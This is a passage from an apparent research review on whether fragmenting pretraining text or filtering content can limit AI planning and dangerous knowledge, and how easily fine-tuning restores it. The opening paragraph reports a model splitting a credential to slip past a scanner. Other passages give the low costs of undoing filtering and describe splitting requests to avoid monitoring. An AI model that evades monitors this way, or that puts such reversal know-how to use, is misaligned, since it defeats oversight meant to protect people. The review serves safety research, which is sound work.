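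Monitoring needs long context too. In another case, the model split a credential in two to get it past a scanner and reassembled it later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. A model trained on fragments might monitor poorly, and if so, the developer would need a separate model trained on intact text to do it.

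### Breaking structure only in chosen documents

A developer could try to limit the damage by breaking up only certain documents, such as plans, procedures and logs of agents at work, and leaving novels, news and reference works intact.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with fine-tuning in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on another model's 4,618 long solutions to mathematical problems, altering the solutions in various ways. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

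| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, a third of the reasoning steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Correct solutions, all the reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit, while wrong answers removed only a third of it. The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long solutions, but more than 92% of them began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Each shuffled solution still had all its steps in one window, so this result is an exception to the earlier finding that sharing a window matters more than order. That finding came mostly from retrieval and short language tests, and order seems to matter much more when a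 document is a chain of reasoning.

The result is promising for a developer because fine-tuning on the shuffled solutions left the model about as good at mathematics as it was before. But the shuffling prevented only the improvement this fine-tuning would have brought, and the model had already learned a great deal from intact text. Shuffling a third of the steps also preserved more than half of the benefit, so partial shuffling would probably not work.

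Finding the right documents is harder. *How2Everything* (2026) extracted 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web documents on 14 topics, so software can find large numbers of explicit instructions. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a collection of 200 billion tokens by both topic and format, which would let a developer select, say, chemistry tutorials. It notes that some documents cover several topics or don't fit any label cleanly.

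A format label would catch a numbered protocol, but plans also appear in heist novels, the minutes of project meetings, and forum threads in which someone slowly gets a machine working. The classifier would have to recognise when later steps depend on earlier ones, whatever the format. It could do this by shuffling the parts of each document and measuring how much worse a reference model predicts them. Shuffling should make a synthesis procedure harder to predict but have little effect on a list of unrelated household tips. The test would also flag many proofs, legal arguments and computer programs, which a developer would usually want the model to learn from.

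The classifier would also need to miss very few documents. If a collection contained 10 million documents with long plans and the classifier found 99% of them, it would still miss 100,000, more than twenty times as many as Li and colleagues needed to improve a model's reasoning. These might have much less effect because they would be spread through pretraining instead of concentrated in fine-tuning, but nobody has measured how many the classifier could miss before the filtering fails.

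Even a perfect classifier would not help if models learn to plan from other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues' result on copying suggests that models can transfer what they learn from one pattern to another. A model might then learn planning from novels and computer programs and apply it to a laboratory procedure. A developer who broke up those documents as well would again damage most of the long texts in the collection.

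## How does this compare with filtering out content?

The evidence for content filtering is much better than the evidence for structure removal. Several groups have pretrained language models without text on a chosen subject, and the models knew less about that subject while keeping nearly all their other abilities. But the subjects were mostly bodies of facts, such as medicine or virology. Planning is a skill, and almost every kind of long text contains examples of it, so developers may not be able to remove it by deleting a particular set of documents.

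### How a filtering pipeline works

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, describes one pipeline in detail. They used five steps to try to produce a model with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons.

1. They gathered labelled examples. Experts labelled biology documents as risky or harmless, and a language model labelled ordinary text, for a total of 198,184 documents.
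2. They trained a classifier on these examples to estimate how likely a document is to contain the unwanted biology.
3. They deleted documents that scored above a threshold. To save computation, they first searched for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and sent only documents with at least two matches to the classifier. About 92% of documents never reached it.
4. They pretrained one model on the full text and others on filtered text, with the same number of tokens for each.
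5. They tested the models on the unwanted biology, on ordinary biology and on unrelated subjects.

The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with at least two matches, or 8.42% of the pretraining collection.

A classifier that does well in tests can still be a poor filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025; not the Chen and colleagues cited earlier) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written definition of harmful content, was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second step after a small fine-tuned classifier. The combination didn't reduce the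 pretrained model's dangerous knowledge at all, while the small classifier on its own did. They suspect this happened because their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real training text.

The same difficulty would be worse for someone building a classifier for plans, because there is no agreed set of labelled plans to start from.

### What filtered models lose

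Chen and colleagues tested their models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to such weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, and a model that guesses scores 25%. By the earlier formula, the share lost is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The filtered model showed no significant drop on general knowledge, code, prose or harmless chemistry and biology, and its results for mathematics were noisy. Filtering had a real but small effect on dangerous knowledge, about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions, and the unfiltered model had little of that knowledge to lose.

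O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The unfiltered one answered half the WMDP biology questions correctly, but they noticed that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore also used a stricter version, in which the model didn't see the options together and they measured which answer it gave the highest probability. Filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall. One of the reading tests asks for the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading the whole passage, so filtering out the biology hadn't damaged the models' ability to use context in this way.

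Deleting a whole document because a few sentences are on the unwanted subject also removes text on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, based on the text on both sides of it. In the most effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and excluded them from the loss.

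They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

After all its training, the largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. When documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower than normal on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

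The slowdown grew with model size, from 61 million parameters upwards. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The subjects they removed were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Larger models normally learn more about a subject from the same kind of text, so they lose more when that text is missing.

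In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show where the unintended damage falls. They also removed medicine from models with about 1 billion parameters and measured how much the loss on the correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Removing tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

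Both methods impaired the model's ability in medicine about three times as much as in biology, and far more than in everything else. Filtering therefore separates the target subject well from distant subjects, but only moderately well from close ones. This suits medicine, because most of what people want from a language model has little to do with it. But planning is closely related to almost everything they want, including explanation, argument, programming and storytelling.

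### What filtered models can still do

A filtered model can use the missing facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. A search tool could supply the same information. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal response to harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the missing biology and gave it the abstract.

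Filtered models can still recognise the subject they know little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

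An attacker with a copy of the model can try to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

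Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance. Their document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, and a token-filtered one needed about 230,000. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure. Average loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas scores on a test of specific facts improve only when it learns facts. The models also differed in size and training.

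Protein models provide another test of durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models learned to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as BERT fills in hidden words. They were scored on how well their predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. Filtering lowered the largest model's score by 0.124 for viral proteins and left its score for other proteins almost unchanged. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models' score on viral proteins by only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' score. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

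Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose steeply with size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100 if they already had suitable text and the skill to use it.

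Getting the text may be the harder part. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the WMDP tests and data together cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data could be harder to assemble. Protein models are easier to repair because viral protein sequences are mostly public. A model limited by structure removal would be similarly easy to repair, because the missing material would be ordinary intact books and manuals.

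### Where do facts and skills come from?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues contrast precise knowledge, which few documents teach, with propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which filtering doesn't seem to remove. Other groups that filtered toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack. Planning doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is an ability, like knowing virology, but its sources may be as scattered across the training data as those of a propensity.

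In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) directly compared the sources of facts and reasoning in two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced each answer. A document's influence is how much the probability of the answer would change if that document counted for slightly more in training.

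They then read the 500 most influential documents for each question. These contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, even when it was present elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, the influential documents for those questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, and code was heavily overrepresented among them. A document that helped with one mathematical question usually helped with others of the same type. Each document also contributed less to a mathematical answer than the top documents contributed to a factual one.

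A developer who wanted a model not to know the height of Mount Everest could look for pages that state it. No similar set of pages exists for calculating a slope, because the model learns that from many worked examples and pieces of code. Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and simple equations, so their evidence doesn't extend to planning. Their documents were also 512 tokens long, and cutting a collection into chunks of that size would leave many of these worked examples intact. Removing structure might therefore limit this kind of skill no better than filtering does.

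The protein experiment shows a similar contrast. At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a virus's fitness more than predictions of its proteins' stability. Maiwald and colleagues think models can transfer more from other proteins for some kinds of prediction than for others. Predictions of stability would plausibly benefit more, since stability depends on physical rules that all proteins share.

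Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's original score. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between the two, but the filtered model had regained part of a missing ability from data that the filter allowed.

Stories may resemble stability more than virology. Roland and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and left out a few topics, such as stories with a deadline. The filtered model predicted deadline stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. This isn't strictly comparable with the figure of 7,000 for medicine, because the model had only 26 million parameters and the researchers calculated the ratio differently. Still, a model can evidently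 learn most of what it needs for deadline stories from stories about other things.

Novels, computer programs, proofs and recipes can all teach a language model to plan. A mathematician, for example, proves a minor result first because the main theorem will need it. These texts share almost no vocabulary, so a list of suspicious words would be useless for finding them, and deleting them all would remove much of the best text in the training data.

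Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would find tokens that make a model better at medicine. For medicine, the two kinds of token overlap enough for filtering to work, but a passage can improve a model's planning without being about planning. Filtering is also sensitive to labelling mistakes, and became much less effective when they randomly flipped a small share of the classifier's decisions. They could partly make up for a weak classifier by deleting more text, but this also weakened the abilities they wanted to keep.

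### Deleting examples of a diffuse behaviour

The most direct attempt to filter out something diffuse used fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee started with OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. It had already been through pretraining, including a later stage rich in mathematics, code and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples to act as an assistant, then picked seven behaviours that had become more common. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal in politics, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

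The researchers used several methods to estimate which examples were most responsible for each behaviour. In one, another language model read and scored every example. Others used the model's internal representations or estimates of influence like those of Ruis and colleagues. The researchers then deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples, repeated the fine-tuning and compared the results with those from deleting the same number at random.

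For most behaviours, targeted deletion worked no better than random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Removing every bold marker from the training examples didn't change the share of answers with bold type. Fine-tuning only on programming problems still produced most of the behaviours, though some were weaker. Refusal was the exception, since targeted deletion reduced it and training on programming alone did not increase it.

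The methods did work on a behaviour with a concentrated source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting a random half of this data lowered the rate only to 13.9%. Deleting a half chosen by a language model lowered it to zero, and 97% of the examples deleted that way were financial advice.

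They offer two explanations for the failures. The cause may be spread thinly over nearly all the examples, or the model may have learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, which then only brought them out. A further test somewhat supports the second explanation. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings, when they started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through the later stage of pretraining.

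This limits what we can conclude from the study about planning. Filtering might work better on a model trained from scratch, because the behaviour couldn't come from earlier training. The behaviours studied were also habits of style and opinion, which a model can learn far more easily than planning. But if a developer can't remove a stock phrase by deleting the examples that seem to teach it, there is little reason to expect the same approach to remove planning, especially from a model that has already learned to plan.

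### Comparing the two approaches

Structure removal avoids one difficulty of content filtering, deciding which documents contain plans, because the developer cuts up every document. The table compares the approaches on this and other points.

| | Content filtering | Structure removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must label | Documents or tokens on the subject | Nothing, if every document gets the same cuts; otherwise, documents with dependent steps |
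| What the model loses | Facts about the subject and some about its neighbours | Links between distant parts of all kinds of text, probably with some harm to reading and use of context |
| How to measure success | Tests of knowledge, or loss on text about the subject | Planning tests that separate planning from accuracy at single steps |
| What the evidence shows | Large, selective losses of knowledge in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters | No direct test on planning |
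| What a user can supply to get around it | A document with the facts | An outline of the steps |

An underrated advantage of filtering is that its effects are easier to measure. Even small models know some medicine, so Rathi and Radford could detect a loss of medical knowledge in models with 61 million parameters by checking how well they predicted medical papers, then track the effect in larger models. Exam questions gave a useful signal only in their largest models. Neither average loss nor small models give a reliable test of planning, so a convincing trial of structure removal would cost much more than a trial of filtering.

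A developer could use both methods, since a filtered model keeps its general skills and a model trained on fragments keeps most of its facts. A malicious user would then have to supply both the facts and the order of the steps. A published protocol contains both, so the combination would help most against harmful tasks that nobody has written down.

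## Can the missing skill be restored after pretraining?

The missing skill can probably be restored, perhaps with little data or computation, but nobody seems to have tried this on a model pretrained on broken text. Developers routinely teach nearly finished models to handle inputs many times longer than their original context windows, often with around 1% of the total training text. Further training on records of agents at work then makes the models better at long tasks. But all these models had read intact text within each window. A model that had seen only fragments could need much more data or computation to learn the skill.

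### What it costs to lengthen a window

Long sequences are expensive to train on, so most developers use short ones for most of pretraining and lengthen the window near the end. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives figures for a version with 7 billion parameters. Its developers extended the window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens in a last stage of 50 billion tokens, out of 6.05 trillion in all:

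share = 50 billion / 6.05 trillion = 0.8%.

Only about a third of the text in that stage came from long documents, which made up about 17 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the total. The rest was short, to protect the model's other skills.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe a larger extension in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They extended the context window of Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters, from 8,192 tokens to more than a million. This took 100.66 billion of the 26.68 trillion training tokens, or 0.4%. The whole run used about 253,000 GPU-hours. If every token had taken the same time, the extension would account for about 950 GPU-hours. The real figure is probably higher because tokens in a longer window attend to more earlier tokens.

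The token budgets listed in *Olmo 3* range from under 20 billion for two models to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. The budget listed for Apertus is 225 billion tokens, about 1.5% of the 15 trillion used for its 8-billion-parameter version.

Developers commonly save long windows for a small share of training at the end, but the smaller V4 model seems to be an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this model trained on 32 trillion tokens, in sequences that grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. The report doesn't give the number of tokens used at each length. But the model trained with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then switched at the 64,000-token stage to a sparser kind, which it used for most of the training. This suggests that most of its training text came in windows of at least 64,000 tokens.

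### What developers adjust

To handle longer contexts, a model with rotary position encoding needs a change to the encoding's base setting as well as training on longer text. The slowest-turning part of the encoding rotates by roughly 1/base radians per token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when extending a model from 4,096 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. At the old base, two tokens 4,096 positions apart differed by about 0.41 radians in this part. At the new base, tokens 131,072 positions apart differ by about 0.13 radians, which is within the range covered in the model's original training.

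YaRN, another common method, stretches the slow rotations and adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on a few tokens. It adds no parameters. *Olmo 3* and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both found that YaRN worked best when applied only to the layers that attend to the whole window. Soofi S has no position encoding, so its developers had none to adjust.

Changing the encoding is not enough by itself. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning with YaRN raised the average score on inputs longer than the training examples from 24.4 with YaRN alone to 59.3 in one comparison, and from 8.9 to 38.2 in another. Some of that gain may come from practice at the tasks rather than from learning to use the new positions.

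Extension can also damage other skills. The average mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during the last stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second stage of about 20 billion tokens, added to recover mathematics, code and reasoning.

### Why a small share may understate the cost

Developers may have chosen a smaller share of long-context training than a model could use. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on about 369 billion tokens in 4,000-token windows, then on about 99 billion in 32,000-token windows. RULER scores were still rising at the end of the second stage, which made up 21% of the total tokens.

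They also trained smaller models with many combinations of the two budgets and fitted a formula to the results:

ln(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β + B_l/D_l^γ + C.

N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, D_s is the number of tokens in short windows, and D_l is the number in long ones. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. Because the terms are added, the long-window term shrinks only as D_l grows, no matter how much short-window training there is. Each further billion long-window tokens helps less than the one before. The formula predicted results for larger models well, but it can't hold indefinitely, because the fitted C is negative and would eventually make ln(LongPPL) negative, which is impossible.

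A more serious limit for structure removal is that all these models had learned from intact text before extension. Training in windows of 8,192 tokens includes many complete recipes, arguments and short stories, so extension mainly teaches the model to do familiar things over greater distances. Training on chunks of 512 tokens would include far fewer complete examples, so the model might have to learn how an early step serves a later goal as well as how to use that link across a long window. The formula has no term for how finely a developer cut up the text.

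Repair doesn't seem to depend entirely on intact long documents, at least for retrieval. In *Which Long Documents Matter*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Jia and colleagues who tested scrambled languages) continued pretraining Qwen2.5-3B on 6 billion tokens, in windows of 128,000 tokens. Training on naturally long documents raised scores above those from training on documents packed together by only 2.5 points on one set of long-context tests and 3.3 on RULER. Intact documents mattered more at greater lengths. The table shows RULER scores at 256,000 tokens for two larger models, each trained on another 20 billion tokens.

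| Text used for extension | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Short documents only | 67.4 | 43.7 |
| About a third replaced by random long documents | 73.1 | 53.1 |
| About a third replaced by selected long documents | 77.2 | 55.9 |

Jia and colleagues selected documents with many key tokens, as LongPPL defines them. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, this selection mostly improved retrieval. Accuracy on recall tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 62.8% to 83.5%, but scores on questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points at any length, and variable tracking did not consistently improve. Extension might therefore restore a model's ability to find things in a long text without restoring its ability to plan.

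Developers can also create long-range links artificially. According to *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen developers added synthetic tasks that required the model to use distant text. About 8 billion of the 50 billion tokens in Olmo 3's context extension came from scientific papers with similar tasks inserted, such as counting how often a word occurs. The developers of dots.llm1 extended their model's context with Tian and colleagues' method, which shuffles chunks of text and trains the model to put them back together, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025).

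It may be hard to tell in advance how well a model will recover. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) pretrained a set of models on 140 billion tokens each, then extended them with the same 10 billion tokens. Scores before extension largely failed to predict long-context scores afterwards, even when the earlier tests were shorter versions of the later ones. A developer who tested a model straight after breaking up its training data would therefore learn little about how it would perform after repair.

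### Training on records of agents

Models also learn long tasks from agent trajectories, which are records of a model acting over many steps. A trajectory might include a request to fix a bug, the files the agent opened, its failed attempts and the final working program. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records help when added to continued pretraining.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 40 billion tokens in windows of 256,000. Ordinary text and code made up 30 billion of the tokens. The other 10 billion came from trajectories of software and office work, which they turned into questions. These required the model to find one item among similar ones, combine evidence from several steps, or follow changes, for example by working out what a file contained after a series of edits. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning on agent tasks and conversations.

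The table shows average scores on fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Verified), longer programming tasks (SWE-Pro), financial research (FSC-V2) and questions about large collections of text (CorpusQA).

| Continued pretraining | SWE-Verified | SWE-Pro | FSC-V2 | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 24.2 | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| With search trajectories | 50.3 | 31.4 | 40.1 | 61.8 |
| With coding trajectories | 52.4 | 34.4 | 39.5 | 61.8 |
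| With both, unaltered | 53.6 | 35.9 | 40.9 | 61.8 |
| With both, turned into questions | 54.4 | 36.4 | 43.5 | 63.8 |

Turning the trajectories into questions helped, but training on unaltered trajectories gave 93% of the improvement on SWE-Verified. Search trajectories alone gave about two thirds of the improvement, even though SWE-Verified tests programming. If long-task skills transfer this easily, a developer can't keep an agent from planning in one field just by leaving out that field's trajectories.

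Some of the gain from 42.1 to 54.4 may have come from ordinary text and code rather than from the trajectories. Every model that received continued pretraining also saw the 30 billion tokens of ordinary text and code in long windows, and Peng and colleagues did not test the effect of that data alone. The gain also did not extend to BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the model trained on all three kinds of question scored 11.8, compared with 12.5 for the one without continued pretraining.

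Peng and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, skipping the continued pretraining and mixing their questions into the final fine-tuning. This raised the SWE-Pro score from 24.2 to 31.1, more than half of the full gain. Qwen3-14B had already learned from a vast amount of intact text, so these results show what trajectories add to an ordinary model, but not how many a model trained on fragments would need.

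### How much long data does an agent need?

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) directly varied the length of the trajectories used to train terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the beginnings of about 59,400 trajectories from a stronger model. They then gave each agent eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing problems.

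| Part of each trajectory used | Successful attempts | Training time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,096 tokens | 78 | 10.2 hours |
| First 8,192 tokens | 97 | 21.7 hours |
| First 12,288 tokens | 111 | 35.4 hours |
| First 16,384 tokens | 110 | 50.8 hours |
| First 8,192, then 16,384 for half of the long trajectories | 122 | 39.1 hours |

Agents trained on the shortest beginnings tended to stop too early. Those trained on longer beginnings recovered from more of their own mistakes, but when the beginnings reached 16,384 tokens, the agents also started to continue unnecessarily.

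The agent in the last row first learned from short beginnings. Dang and colleagues then continued its training on about 19,600 long trajectories, the half whose later parts the short-trained model assigned the highest probability. It did better than the agent trained on every long trajectory, and training took 23% less time. With only a quarter of the long trajectories, about 9,800, the agent still had 114 successes.

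Dang and colleagues emphasise the choice of trajectories, but it made little difference when half of them were used. The least probable half led to 120 successes, which is within the normal variation between runs. Most of the gain in that comparison probably came from training in two stages or from the additional passes through the data. The choice mattered more with three quarters of the trajectories. The most probable three quarters led to 126 successes, and the least probable led to 114.

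Their theory explains why longer trajectories eventually stop helping. Suppose an agent learns from the first H decisions in each of N trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, and under certain assumptions,

extra error over the full task ≤ B(H) + c × √((C(H) + ln(2/δ)) / N).

B(H) measures how badly an agent can do on the full task after learning the first H decisions as well as possible. It falls to zero when H covers the whole task. C(H) measures how varied the situations become and grows with H, and c is a constant. The aim of structure removal would be to keep a gap like B(H) large. But the formula bounds errors in copying the stronger model, which are not the same as failures on the task. In practice, agents that saw only the first 4,096 tokens still had 71% as many successes as those that saw 16,384.

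This is encouraging for anyone trying to restore a skill, but the experiment cut trajectories short only during fine-tuning, so the agents may have relied on planning ability that Qwen3-8B had gained from intact text.

### A developer with customers to serve

A developer who breaks up pretraining data may later restore the skill because customers want it. Recent reports show this demand. NVIDIA presents *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) as suited to long-running agents, and describes extending the model's context to a million tokens and then training it on agent tasks with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The A.X K2 report also cites agents' planning needs as a reason to extend context. DeepSeek added agent data to its continued pretraining.

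Long-context training probably helps such agents. Qiao and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning on agent tasks to versions of their model that had different amounts of long-context training. The versions with more of it generally did better at web search and tool use, although the scores fluctuated.

Developers can build long training examples from separate steps. In *SOLAR-RL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained a model's attempts at individual steps on a phone into longer sequences, found the first mistake in each, and rewarded the steps before it. Their agent trained without practising in a live environment and completed 33.7% of the tasks on AndroidWorld, a test in working phone apps. The method still needed expert examples with the steps in order, so it would not work on text that had lost all trace of that order.

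Broken pretraining data would hardly constrain this developer, who has the intact text, the computing power and a commercial reason to use them. It might slow the recovery of the missing skill or leave some lasting weakness. To keep the limit in place, the developer would also have to give up most long-context training, agent trajectories and reinforcement learning. The graph experiments showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to make long plans without long documents. The limit would then depend mainly on the developer's decision to forgo later training, which a change of management could reverse.

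### A user with a plan

A user of a hosted model can't change its parameters but can supply notes, a list of steps or software that tracks progress. Zhou and colleagues mention UI-Mem, which stores reusable workflows, skills for parts of a task and common failures while an agent learns. The system improved transfer between tasks and apps. A user could keep a similar store outside the model, but no one appears to have tested whether that would make up for pretraining on fragments.

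As with an outline in the prompt, this would help most when the user already knows the steps. Training on broken data might still limit a user who doesn't know them, because a model working from notes has to choose between approaches and notice when one has failed. A developer can also monitor a hosted model, though this is harder when a user splits a project into harmless-looking requests.

### Someone with the weights

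Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can train the model further. The selective training by Dang and colleagues took 39.1 hours on four GPUs, or about 157 GPU-hours, which a small group could manage. By the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token, the continued pretraining in *TrajLong* took about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the extra computation for attention over long windows. That is about 140 times what Maiwald and colleagues needed to undo content filtering in their largest protein model.

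*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) reports that two released chat models became significantly worse after continued pretraining on long documents. The paper suggests that the documents may have been no better than the original training data, and that the training may have disrupted the models' ability to follow instructions. But both models could already handle long inputs, so they had less to gain than a model trained on fragments.

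Whether broken data would stop this person depends on how much intact text it takes to repair the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, repair with 1% as much text would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,750 GPU-hours on GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If repair took half as much text as the original pretraining, it would take about 87,500 GPU-hours, and the person would do better to download a model that another developer had trained on intact text.
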